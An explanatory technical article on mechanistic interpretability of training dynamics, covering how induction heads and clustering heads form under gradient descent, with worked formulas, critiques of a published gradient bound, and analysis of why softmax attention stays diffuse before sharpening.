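# How Attention and Embedding Circuits Form During Gradient Descent

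## What is a circuit, and how can its formation be watched?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given a stretch of text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Engineers choose its architecture and training data, but they do not write the rules by which it predicts. Those rules are encoded in its weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts little by little. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the rules from the weights. Researchers in this field have found circuits, which are small groups of components that together do a recognisable job. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of this work treats the trained model as a fixed object. A smaller literature studies how circuits form during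 training.

### From text to prediction

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In toy experiments they are often single digits. The model learns a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token embedding. Because the order of tokens matters, many transformers add a second vector for each place in the sequence, called the position embedding. The word "dog" in third place enters the network as the "dog" vector plus the third-place vector. Other designs build relative distance into the attention computation described below.

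From then on each position carries one vector through the network, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After $L$ layers it equals

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention layer at depth $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless some layer cancels it by adding its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with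 only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore use separate parts of the stream and have nothing to do with each other. For a circuit to form across layers, a later head has to come to read the part that an earlier head writes.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

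### One attention head

Only the attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. At the current position $t$ it computes a query, $q_t = W_Q x_t$. For every position $j$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. Later positions are out of bounds, because a language model must predict them. The attention score of position $j$ measures how well its key fits the query:

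$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

with $d$ the number of dimensions in a key. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, mapped back into the residual stream by $W_O$:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{m \le t} e^{s_{t,m}}}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

The weights $A_{t,j}$ make up the attention pattern. With three positions and equal scores, each position gets a third of the weight. If one score rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, that position gets 0.79 of the weight, and at a score of 4 it gets 0.96. An untrained head has small, nearly equal scores, so it averages over all available positions. Once a head has a specific function, it usually puts most of its weight on a few positions.

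An attention head's queries and keys determine where it reads from, and its values and output matrix determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two functions are separable. The first depends only on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK circuit, and the second only on $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit. This separation can cause errors in a one-layer model. A head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep". It copies the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

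### Training steps, and a second meaning of "dynamics"

Training begins with random weights. The model predicts each next token in a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came. A probability of one half gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, which is the gradient, and moves all the weights a short way downhill:

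$$\theta_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $s$ counts the training steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of each step. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is an average over a batch, a few sequences drawn from the training data, so each step uses a noisy estimate of the true slope. The rule changes each weight according to its own slope and has no term for circuits. A circuit exists once enough weights have reached values that work together.

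Papers plot training against either steps or tokens. With a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, one step processes 16,384 tokens, so training on one billion tokens takes about 61,000 steps. The choice of unit can reverse which of two runs appears to form a circuit earlier. When Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) reduced the batch size in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the circuit they were tracking appeared after more steps but fewer tokens.

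To study a training run afterwards, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at chosen moments. The spacing of these checkpoints matters. Aoyama and colleagues saved 30 over one billion tokens and placed most of them near the start, with the first at 250,000 tokens, because earlier work had placed the event they were studying somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens. The public OLMo language models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, but the first comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to capture this event.

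The literature uses "dynamics" for two processes. When a trained model runs on a text, the vector at each position changes from layer to layer while the weights stay fixed. During training, the weights change from step to step. A first-layer head always runs before a second-layer head, but gradient descent could form either one first. From here on, "dynamics" means change over training steps unless stated otherwise.

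### A circuit that needs two heads

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to a particular behaviour. Its nodes are components such as attention heads, and its edges are the connections through which one component feeds another. Researchers can test whether a circuit is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour is damaged. They can test whether it is sufficient by overwriting everything outside it with activations from a different input and checking whether the circuit still reproduces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a proposed circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. A circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, so its boundary depends partly on where the researcher stops searching.

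Circuits do many different jobs. A clustering head, for example, maps sequences that call for the same answer to the same point. The best-studied circuit predicts B if the text contained A followed by B and A has just appeared again. It does this for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. This is in-context learning, in which the model uses an association from its input without changing its weights. In-weights learning instead stores the association in the weights during training.

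A single head in the first layer cannot carry out this rule, because its score for a position depends only on the vectors at that position and at the current one. The vector at B's position encodes B and its place in the sequence, but not the A before it. The head could match the current A with the earlier A, but copying from there would yield A again. Attending a fixed distance back would not help either, because the distance between the two occurrences varies. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models instead do a weaker kind of copying, in which heads attend to earlier tokens that would be plausible after the current one and raise the probability of those tokens.

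The rule becomes possible with two layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream, so the position of B also carries the information "preceded by A". A head in a later layer forms its query from the current A, matches it against that information, and so attends to B. Its values and output matrix then raise the logit of B. This second head is the induction head, and the pair is the induction circuit. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, remark that presumably neither head lowers the loss much without the other. It is therefore puzzling how gradient descent arrives at both.

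In large models, the weights are too tangled to check this wiring directly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens shown twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must increase the predicted probability that this token comes next. Because the sequence is random, the head can't rely on word pairs common in ordinary text. Heads meet the two conditions to varying degrees, so induction heads are the cluster that meets them most strongly.

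### Tracking a circuit through training

The simplest way to watch a circuit form is to plot it during training. If a model's embeddings have two dimensions, a researcher can plot them all at every checkpoint to see which tokens move closer together, and draw each attention pattern as a grid that changes over time. Larger models' embeddings must be projected onto a few dimensions, and comparing checkpoints is harder. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a direction that represents something at one checkpoint need not represent it at the next. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the model's predictions. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and plotted the two directions in which these losses varied most. Such a plot shows when a model's behaviour starts to change in a different way, but not which components are responsible.

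Behavioural scores each measure one ability. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues compares the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, and so measures how much the model gains from the extra context. Associative recall is a more specific test. It measures how often, on a repeated random sequence, the model's top prediction matches the token that came next the first time. This kind of accuracy can miss progress because, as Aoyama and colleagues note, the correct token may climb from rank 50,257, the bottom of the vocabulary, to rank 2 without changing the score. In the training run they show, accuracy rose slightly later than the measures of individual heads.

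The most common of those head-level measures is the prefix-matching score. The researcher shows the model a random sequence of $n$ tokens twice in a row and averages the attention that the head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\; i-(n-1)}$$

Aoyama and colleagues normally use 50 tokens, but five are enough to show the arithmetic. The input is A B C D E A B C D E, and the weights in the table below are invented.

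| Current token (position) | Token to attend to (position) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| A (6) | B (2) | 0.9 |
| B (7) | C (3) | 0.8 |
| C (8) | D (4) | 0.9 |
| D (9) | E (5) | 0.7 |
| E (10) | A (6) | 0.7 |

The average is 0.8. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.13.

Singh and colleagues use a variant for inputs such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for images, the digits stand for their labels, and the model has to supply the label of the last image. They subtract the fifth token's attention to the fourth token, which is the wrong label, from its attention to the second, which is the correct one. A head that puts 0.45 of its attention on each label scores zero, which is appropriate because it attends to the labels without favoring the correct one.

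Both measures show where a head attends, but not whether the model uses the information it retrieves. Olsson and colleagues describe a head, in a 40-layer model, that takes part in translation between English, French and German. Its prefix-matching score is 0.85, but its copying score, which measures how far a head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to, is only 0.20. They guess that later layers process its output further. Logit attribution, which measures a head's direct effect on the final logits, would understate such a head's total effect because it leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

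Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a head. The researcher removes the head, usually by setting its output to zero, and records how much worse the model does. Olsson and colleagues did this for every head at every checkpoint of their small models, more than 50,000 ablations, but did not attempt it on their largest models, where it would have taken far more compute. Repeating the test during training can show that a head's role has changed. In the two-layer models of Singh and colleagues, the direct contribution of the first-layer heads to the output lowered the loss early in training, but by the end removing that contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 per cent.

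The results of an ablation depend on exactly what the researcher removes. Most of the ablations that Olsson and colleagues report kept the attention patterns of later heads as they were in the intact model. This can make a previous-token head look almost useless, because it contributes to the induction circuit by affecting a later head's attention pattern. Redundancy can also hide a head's importance, since other heads could compensate for its removal. Singh and colleagues found that removing their strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet that head alone still reached 98 per cent with every other second-layer head switched off. A researcher who removed heads only one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

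All of these methods examine checkpoints from a finished run. If two things change together across checkpoints, either may have caused the other, or a third may have caused both. Singh and colleagues therefore intervene during training. Their method, clamping, overwrites chosen activations at every step while gradient descent trains everything else. For instance, it can fix an attention pattern in its ideal form or switch a head off. When they left only one of the eight second-layer heads active from the start, the network still learned the task, whichever head it was, but somewhat later. The extra heads evidently speed up learning without being required for it, which checkpoints from the ordinary run could not have established. However, a clamped run differs from the run it is meant to explain. If supplying a part ready-made speeds up learning, that part was a bottleneck in this network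 on this task, but a separate experiment would be needed to test whether it is also one in a large language model.

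## What does a circuit look like as it forms in a model small enough to draw?

Prefix-matching scores and ablations reduce a circuit to a few numbers, but in a small enough model, researchers can look at the circuit itself. In *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) trained a transformer with two-dimensional embeddings, so that every vector inside it can be plotted as a point on a page. They made videos of the points moving during training. The circuit that formed clusters inputs that the model can treat alike, and they named it the clustering head in their 2025 revision.

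### Sparse modular addition

The model reads 12 digits and must give the sum of the first five modulo $p$, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. For $p = 2$, the digits are 0 and 1, and the answer is 1 when the first five contain an odd number of ones. The sequence 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 has three ones among its first five digits, so its answer is 1. For $p = 3$, the digits run from 0 to 2, and a sequence that begins 2 1 1 0 2 has the answer 0 because the sum is 6. The model has to learn from examples that the last seven digits don't matter. In full modular addition, every input matters, and *Clustering and Alignment* describes two-dimensional embeddings for that task that settle into grids and circles.

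With $p = 2$, a model must use all five relevant digits to do better than guessing. If it used only four, the fifth would still decide the answer, and that digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Theorists study closely related problems. For example, *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) analyses how a one-layer transformer learns to tell whether certain subsequences occur an even number of times.

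Odonnat and colleagues trained on 2,048 sequences drawn at random, with repeats allowed. For $p = 2$ only 4,096 sequences exist, so the training set contains roughly 1,600 different ones, and each of the 32 possible beginnings appears about 64 times with varying endings. For $p = 3$ there are 531,441 sequences, and the training set covers less than 0.5% of them. A network that only memorised its examples would fail on the rest, so high accuracy on new sequences means it has found at least some of what the answer depends on.

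### A transformer on a flat page

The network has one attention head and one feedforward layer. It adds the token embedding $E(x_t)$ of the digit in position $t$ to the position embedding $P(t)$, both with two coordinates, and rescales the sum to length one:

$$z_t = \frac{E(x_t) + P(t)}{\lVert E(x_t) + P(t) \rVert}$$

All these vectors lie on a circle. With two digits and 12 positions there are 24 of them.

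Instead of computing a query at every position, the head has a single learned one, $q$, which the plots show as an arrow from the centre of the circle. The closer a point lies to the direction of the arrow, the more attention it receives. A $2 \times 2$ value matrix $V$ transforms the points, and the head averages the results:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{z_t \cdot q/\sqrt{2}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{12} e^{z_m \cdot q/\sqrt{2}}}, \qquad \xi = \sum_{t=1}^{12} a_t\, V z_t$$

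The average $\xi$ is the sequence embedding, a single point that stands for all 12 digits. Odonnat and colleagues left out the key and output matrices because these would add weights without letting the model compute anything new. The feedforward layer then computes

$$\zeta = \xi + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \sigma\!\left(\frac{w_i \cdot \xi}{\lVert \xi \rVert} + b_i\right) u_i$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden neurons, $w_i$, $b_i$ and $u_i$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a smooth threshold function called GELU. The logit of answer $y$ is $E(y) \cdot \zeta$, so the vectors that represent digits at the input also represent answers at the output. Because of the division by $\lVert \xi \rVert$, the hidden neurons respond only to the direction in which $\xi$ lies from the origin, and not to its distance.

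The plotting tool, which Odonnat and colleagues call a visual sandbox, draws each of these stages: the position embeddings, the points on the circle with the query arrow, the attention pattern, the points after $V$, the sequence embeddings, and a map of the output probability over the plane. To make clusters visible, the plots for $p = 2$ follow 40 sequences, built from ten beginnings and four endings. The beginning 0 0 0 0 1 appears with all four endings, and their points coincide once the model ignores the last seven digits. The beginning 0 0 1 0 0 has the same number of ones, so its four points join the others once the model also ignores order.

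### The ideal circuit

Replacing any of the last seven digits in a sequence, or reordering the first five, does not change the answer. Odonnat and colleagues derive an ideal circuit by building both invariances into the embeddings and the attention.

For the model to ignore the ending, the query must point towards the embeddings of the first five positions and away from those of the other seven. Softmax never gives a position zero weight, so how attention is divided also depends on the query's length. If the first five embeddings lay exactly in the direction of $q$ and the other seven exactly opposite, a query of length 1 would put 75 per cent of the attention on the first five positions, and a query of length 5 would put 99.9 per cent there.

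For the model to ignore order, the first five positions must share one position embedding. A 1 in third place then gives the same point on the circle as a 1 in first place. Let $c_0$ be the point for a 0 in any of these positions, and $c_1$ the point for a 1. If attention is equal over the five positions and zero elsewhere, each has a weight of one fifth, and a beginning with $n$ ones gives

$$\xi = \frac{5-n}{5}\,V c_0 + \frac{n}{5}\,V c_1 = V c_0 + \frac{n}{5}\,V (c_1 - c_0)$$

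Each additional 1 moves $\xi$ by the same step, $V(c_1 - c_0)/5$, so the six possible values of $n$ give six evenly spaced points on a straight line.

| Ones among the first five digits | Number of beginnings | Example | Distance along the line | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 1 1 0 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
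| 4 | 5 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 32 beginnings thus shrink to six equivalence classes, although there are only two answers. Attention cannot merge them further in this design because it takes an average, which moves steadily in one direction as the number of ones grows, while the answer alternates. The feedforward layer must therefore map the six points to two answers. Its hidden neurons can separate the points only if the line through them misses the origin, since otherwise several points would lie in the same direction. It does, as long as $c_0$ and $c_1$ are not on one straight line through the centre of the circle and $V$ does not flatten the plane.

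Because the answers alternate, a perfect classifier needs five boundaries along the line. A single boundary in the middle, with the answer 0 on the side with fewer ones, classifies 22 of the 32 beginnings correctly, or 69 per cent. Three boundaries can classify 30 correctly, or 94 per cent, missing only 0 0 0 0 0 and 1 1 1 1 1. In some of their comparisons, Odonnat and colleagues count a run as successful if its accuracy exceeds 90 per cent, so a network that always failed on those two beginnings could still pass.

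The even spacing depends on equal attention, which requires $c_0$ and $c_1$ to make the same angle with the query. If every 1 instead received three times the weight of a 0, the points would stay on the same line but lie at 0, 0.43, 0.67, 0.82, 0.92 and 1. The six classes would still be distinct and in order, but they would be crowded together near 1, where small errors in a boundary would matter more.

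In general, with $k$ relevant positions and $p$ digits, the number of classes is the number of ways to distribute $k$ positions over $p$ values:

$$\binom{k+p-1}{k}$$

This gives 6 points for $k = 5$ and $p = 2$, and 21 for $p = 3$, where there are 243 beginnings. With equal attention, those 21 points form a triangular grid with six points along each side, and the corners represent the beginnings 0 0 0 0 0, 1 1 1 1 1 and 2 2 2 2 2. The hidden neurons receive only the directions of these points from the origin, so the points are considerably harder to classify than six points on a line.

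### The circuits that training produces

Trained networks deviate from this design. In many runs by Odonnat and colleagues, the head still attended to some of the last seven positions, but the value matrix $V$ made this attention harmless. For example, a 0 and a 1 at position 7 are different points on the circle, so if the head attends to that position, they would normally move $\xi$ to different places. If $V$ maps both to the same point, $\xi$ no longer depends on which one is there.

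This repair has limits. A matrix can merge two points only by flattening the direction between them, and in a plane $V$ can flatten only one direction without reducing everything to a single point. It must preserve the direction between $c_0$ and $c_1$, because the count of ones lies along it. An exact repair also requires the 0 and the 1 at position 7 to receive equal attention, because the weights sum to one and a change at one position would alter all the others. A researcher who saw only such a head's attention pattern would conclude that the model uses digits that have no influence on its answer.

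Some heads concentrate their attention on relevant digits with particular values, such as ones but not zeros. Odonnat and colleagues report that the sequence embedding can still encode the sum. For this to work, a little attention has to remain elsewhere, so that the share going to the ones grows with their number. If all the attention went to the ones, four of them would give the same result as one, because the average of identical vectors doesn't depend on how many there are.

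Other networks learn the invariances only in part. In one plotted example, $\xi$ still depends on the digit in position 6, and the model treats only positions 2, 3 and 4 as interchangeable. This leaves up to $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 32$ groups, from two possible digits at each of positions 1, 5 and 6 and zero to three ones across positions 2, 3 and 4. Every group still has one correct answer, so the network can be fully accurate, but its feedforward layer has to separate more regions. In a curriculum experiment, only networks with the six ideal clusters went on to master $p = 3$ completely.

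Occasionally the clusters follow an unconventional pattern, but the network still answers new sequences correctly. Accuracy on new data is therefore not enough to determine which circuit a network has, even on a task this simple. Odonnat and colleagues sorted the networks by inspection and describe the frequencies only in words such as "frequently" and "occasionally", so it is unclear how common each variant is.

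### Clusters first, then a classifier

In the run that Odonnat and colleagues use as their main illustration, the loss leaves its initial plateau in two drops. At epoch 244 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the sequence embeddings have no clear structure. By epoch 260, after the first drop, they have formed clusters. At epoch 340, the feedforward layer classifies some of the clusters correctly. By epoch 365, the loss has dropped again as the layer learned to classify the rest.

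Before the first drop, the weights seem to change without making progress, and then they all change quickly and the sequence embeddings take on a fairly definite arrangement. During the second drop, the feedforward weights keep changing at a steady pace, although the boundaries they define shift considerably. Cluster sizes may help explain the second drop, since each of the two largest clusters holds 10 of the 32 beginnings. A boundary that slowly crosses one of them changes the answer for almost a third of all sequences within a short time.

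The second drop comes soon after the first, and in some runs the two coincide. The feedforward layer is also learning during the first drop. The gradient that reaches the query and the value matrix passes partly through the feedforward weights, so how the clusters form depends on what that layer is computing at the time. "Clusters first" therefore describes only the order in which the parts reach their final form.

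Odonnat and colleagues also tracked the size of the gradient for each layer. It peaks when the loss drops and is small on the plateau. They take this as a sign that the network escapes from a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction still lowers the loss. The measurement fits this explanation but does not establish it, because the gradient would also be small on a long, nearly flat slope. Telling the two apart requires second derivatives of the loss, which they leave to future work.

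The length of the plateau is hard to predict. With the same initial weights and batch design, changing only the learning rate or the number of hidden neurons moved test accuracy after 1,000 epochs anywhere between about 50 and nearly 100 per cent. Averaging over 100 runs gave smoother curves. Some runs counted as failures may still have been on the plateau when training stopped.

### What a bound on the gradient can explain

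To account for the shape of the loss curve, Odonnat and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gradient. In simplified notation it is

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) \rVert \le C(\theta)\,\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\theta)}$$

The factor $C(\theta)$ grows with the size of the token embeddings, the value matrix and the feedforward weights. The error $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ is the average total variation distance between the predicted and the correct distribution over answers. Since every sequence has exactly one correct answer, this equals the average probability that the model assigns to wrong answers. Odonnat and colleagues argue that a large error early in training allows large gradients and a steep fall in the loss, and that the bound tightens as the model improves.

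The second half of the argument is reasonable. If the average error falls from 0.5 to 0.01, its square root falls from 0.71 to 0.1, so the bound becomes about seven times tighter unless growth in the weights offsets this. The first half does not fit the plateau, where the model still performs at chance and the error is close to 0.5, about where it started. The bound permits a large gradient there, but the measured gradient is small. It becomes large only when the first drop begins, when the error has barely changed.

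Cancellation explains how a large error and a small gradient can go together. The gradient is an average over sequences. For a network that guesses, a sequence with the answer 1 calls for a higher logit for 1, and a sequence with the answer 0 calls for a lower one. Now consider a change to some weight that raises this logit in proportion to $n$, the number of ones. Over the 32 beginnings, the odd values of $n$ contribute $1 \cdot 5 + 3 \cdot 10 + 5 \cdot 1 = 40$ in favour of the change. The even values contribute $2 \cdot 10 + 4 \cdot 5 = 40$ against it, and the total is zero. The same holds for every effect that is a polynomial in $n$ of degree four or less:

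$$\sum_{n=0}^{5} (-1)^n \binom{5}{n}\, n^r = 0 \qquad \text{for } r = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$$

Only an effect that bends back and forth along the line, roughly as the answers do, leaves a substantial signal. Other effects cancel, apart from a little noise that remains because the training set is finite. The proof of the bound does not account for this cancellation. At one step it replaces the size of the average gradient with the average of the sizes for individual sequences, which cannot cancel because sizes are never negative.

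The bound has other weaknesses. It assumes that the token and position embeddings stay fixed, whereas the experiments train them, and the position embeddings are precisely what has to merge for the ideal clusters to form. The proof also contains a slip. It uses the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{\lVert \xi \rVert}\left(I - \frac{\xi \xi^\top}{\lVert \xi \rVert^2}\right)$$

and treats it as a projection with norm 1, but its norm is $1/\lVert \xi \rVert$. In the plotted circuits the sequence embeddings lie less than one unit from the origin, so this factor is greater than 1. The bound would need an added assumption that $\xi$ stays a certain distance away from the origin. Close to the origin the factor grows without limit, and the same steepness causes some of this model's loss spikes.

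Even a correct bound on the gradient would not directly limit how fast the weights move in these experiments, because Odonnat and colleagues trained with Adam. This variant of gradient descent divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient does not by itself mean a small step. This fits their observation that the weights wander on the plateau.

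Odonnat and colleagues also argue that the gradient is zero at an ideal clustering head, and conclude that gradient descent can learn such a circuit. The gradient is zero there because each of its terms contains the prediction error as a factor, and the ideal network makes no errors. But the same argument would apply to any network with perfect predictions, whatever its circuit, and they acknowledge that it gives no conditions under which training reaches that point. The gradient also reaches zero only in the limit. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly one, so enlarging $V$ and the vectors $u_i$ together would always lower the loss of a fully accurate network a little further. The evidence that gradient descent finds clustering heads comes from the training runs.

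### How the initial weights shape the final circuit

The variant a network ends up with appears to depend largely on its random initial weights. Odonnat and colleagues found that the attention patterns at the beginning and end of training were strikingly similar. When they kept the initial weights but changed the batch size, the learning rate and other settings, the final arrangement hardly changed, although the settings had a large effect on how soon a network left the plateau.

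This could explain the faulty attention. If the random query happens to point towards position 7, training does not have to redirect it, because adjusting the value matrix also solves the problem. The trained model would then keep an effect of its random initialization that has no function in the task.

Odonnat and colleagues made this comparison by eye. They report no measure of similarity and no baseline figure, such as how closely one network's final pattern resembles another network's initial one. The runs with altered settings are better evidence, because there they deliberately kept the initial weights the same while changing something else.

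### Wider embeddings and larger models

Using only two embedding dimensions makes the circuit visible but the task harder to learn. Odonnat and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of six embedding sizes, from 2 to 32 dimensions. Some of the two-dimensional networks failed, while all those with eight or more dimensions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. The successful networks also used their hidden neurons more fully, with fewer outputs close to zero for a given input. Some of the trouble seen in the two-dimensional model may therefore come from having too few dimensions rather than from the task itself.

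They also looked for the two-stage pattern in wider networks, and report that drops in the loss again coincide with large gradients at 3 and at 64 dimensions. The three-dimensional example adds little because its accuracy stays between about 48 and 58 per cent, so that network never learned the task and cannot show a classifier being completed. In the 64-dimensional example, the loss falls by several orders of magnitude. But nobody can draw 64-dimensional embeddings directly, so the match is in the loss and gradient curves, not in the movement of clusters.

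*A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, a retitled version of the study, is on the programme of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Its abstract again reports clustering heads, two-stage learning and loss spikes on sparse modular addition. It presents them as a source of insight into the pretraining of large language models, but mentions no clustering head in a language model. Looking for one there would be harder, because a researcher would first have to work out which stretches of text the model can treat as equivalent, whereas the definition of sparse modular addition already specifies which inputs are equivalent.

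## Why does attention stay diffuse for so long and then sharpen?

In the 12-digit task, the loss stayed flat because sequences with opposite answers cancelled each other's gradients. The attention formula also makes it hard for a head to learn to find one relevant token in a long sequence. The head starts by averaging over all the tokens, so the relevant one contributes very little to its output, and the gradient that could increase that contribution is small for the same reason.

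### The gradient through softmax

Consider one query that can attend to $T$ positions. Position $j$ has score $s_j$, attention weight $A_j$ and value $v_j$, and the head's output is $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$. Raising one score increases that position's weight and reduces all the others:

$$\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial s_j} = A_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - A_j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j - o)$$

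Let $g = -\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial o$ be the direction in which moving the output lowers the loss fastest. The chain rule then gives the push that gradient descent applies to each score and each value:

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = A_j\; g \cdot (v_j - o), \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j} = A_j\, g$$

Gradient descent raises a token's attention score if that token's value would improve the output more than the current average does. The gradients for the score and the value matrix both contain the attention weight $A_j$, which is $1/T$ when attention is uniform over $T$ tokens. The value matrix's gradient sums terms with this factor over all positions. If the other tokens are unrelated to the target, their terms average out over many examples, leaving the relevant token's term, which is also of order $1/T$.

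The score gradient has a second factor, $g \cdot (v_j - o)$. Until the value matrix has learned something useful, this factor is zero or random, so the gradient doesn't consistently increase attention to the relevant token. The values, in turn, learn slowly because attention to that token is low. The scores and the values both start with a signal of order $1/T$.

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025), like several other works, uses a related bound. If the scores differ by at most $\delta$, changing them by one unit in total moves the attention pattern by an amount of order $e^{\delta}/T$. Because of the exponential, attention responds much more readily once the scores have started to separate.

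### A steady climb that looks like a jump

Suppose the relevant token's score exceeds all the others, which are equal, by a gap $\Delta$. Its attention weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

For $T = 512$ this gives the following values. The last column is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, the rate at which the weight rises as the gap widens.

| Score gap $\Delta$ | Weight on the relevant token | Rate of increase |
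|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If the gap widened at a constant speed from 0 to 8, the first half of the climb would add less than 0.1 to the attention weight and the second half about 0.76. A plot of the weight would show a long flat stretch and then a jump, even though the gap grew steadily. The weight reaches one half at $\Delta = \ln(T-1)$, which is 6.2 here. A longer sequence needs a larger gap to reach one half, but the rise from 10 to 90 per cent always takes 4.4 units of gap.

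In practice the gap does not widen at a constant speed. It speeds up as the values improve, which makes the jump sharper still.

### One relevant token

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, designed a task that isolates this interaction. In single-location regression, the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ coordinates each, and the target is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix, $y^* = W^* x_T$. A model has to learn where to look and what to do with the vector it finds there. Their toy model has one learned score per position and no queries or keys:

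$$y = W \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{softmax}(a)_t\, x_t$$

It starts with equal scores and $W = 0$, and minimises the squared error. Under these conditions two numbers describe the whole model: the gap $\Delta$, and the progress $w$ of the matrix $W$ towards $W^*$, which equals $\sqrt{d}$ when the two match. Zucchet and colleagues use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If $r = \sqrt d - \alpha w$ stands for what the output still lacks, their equations become

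$$\dot w = \frac{1}{d}\left(\alpha\, r - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{T-1}\, w\right)$$

$$\dot\Delta = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\, w}{d}\left(r + \frac{1-\alpha}{T-1}\, w\right)$$

The dots denote rates of change over training. Inside each pair of large brackets, the first term comes from the relevant token and the second from the noise that the other tokens add to the average. This noise slows the growth of $w$ but widens the gap, because concentrating attention removes it.

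At the start $w = 0$, so the gap does not move at all, while $w$ grows at the rate $\lambda = 1/(\sqrt d\,T)$. Close to the start the solution is

$$w = \sinh(\lambda t), \qquad \Delta = \cosh(\lambda t) - 1$$

When $w$ has reached 0.1, the gap is still only 0.005. The matrix has to learn something before attention can follow, and then each accelerates the other. From the same approximation, Zucchet and colleagues estimate the time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$:

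$$T_\varepsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\right)$$

Apart from the logarithm, the plateau's length therefore grows in proportion to sequence length and to the square root of the dimension. Their simulations follow this scaling closely, but the formula overestimates the plateau's length. With $d = 64$, $T = 512$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, it gives about 18,000 units of training time, whereas the power law they fitted to simulations gives about 5,600. The approximation treats attention as growing linearly with the gap, but it grows exponentially. With the exponential kept, the two equations imply $w^2 \approx 2\Delta$ along the plateau and an escape time of roughly $1.25\sqrt d\,T$, or about 5,100 units, with no logarithm.

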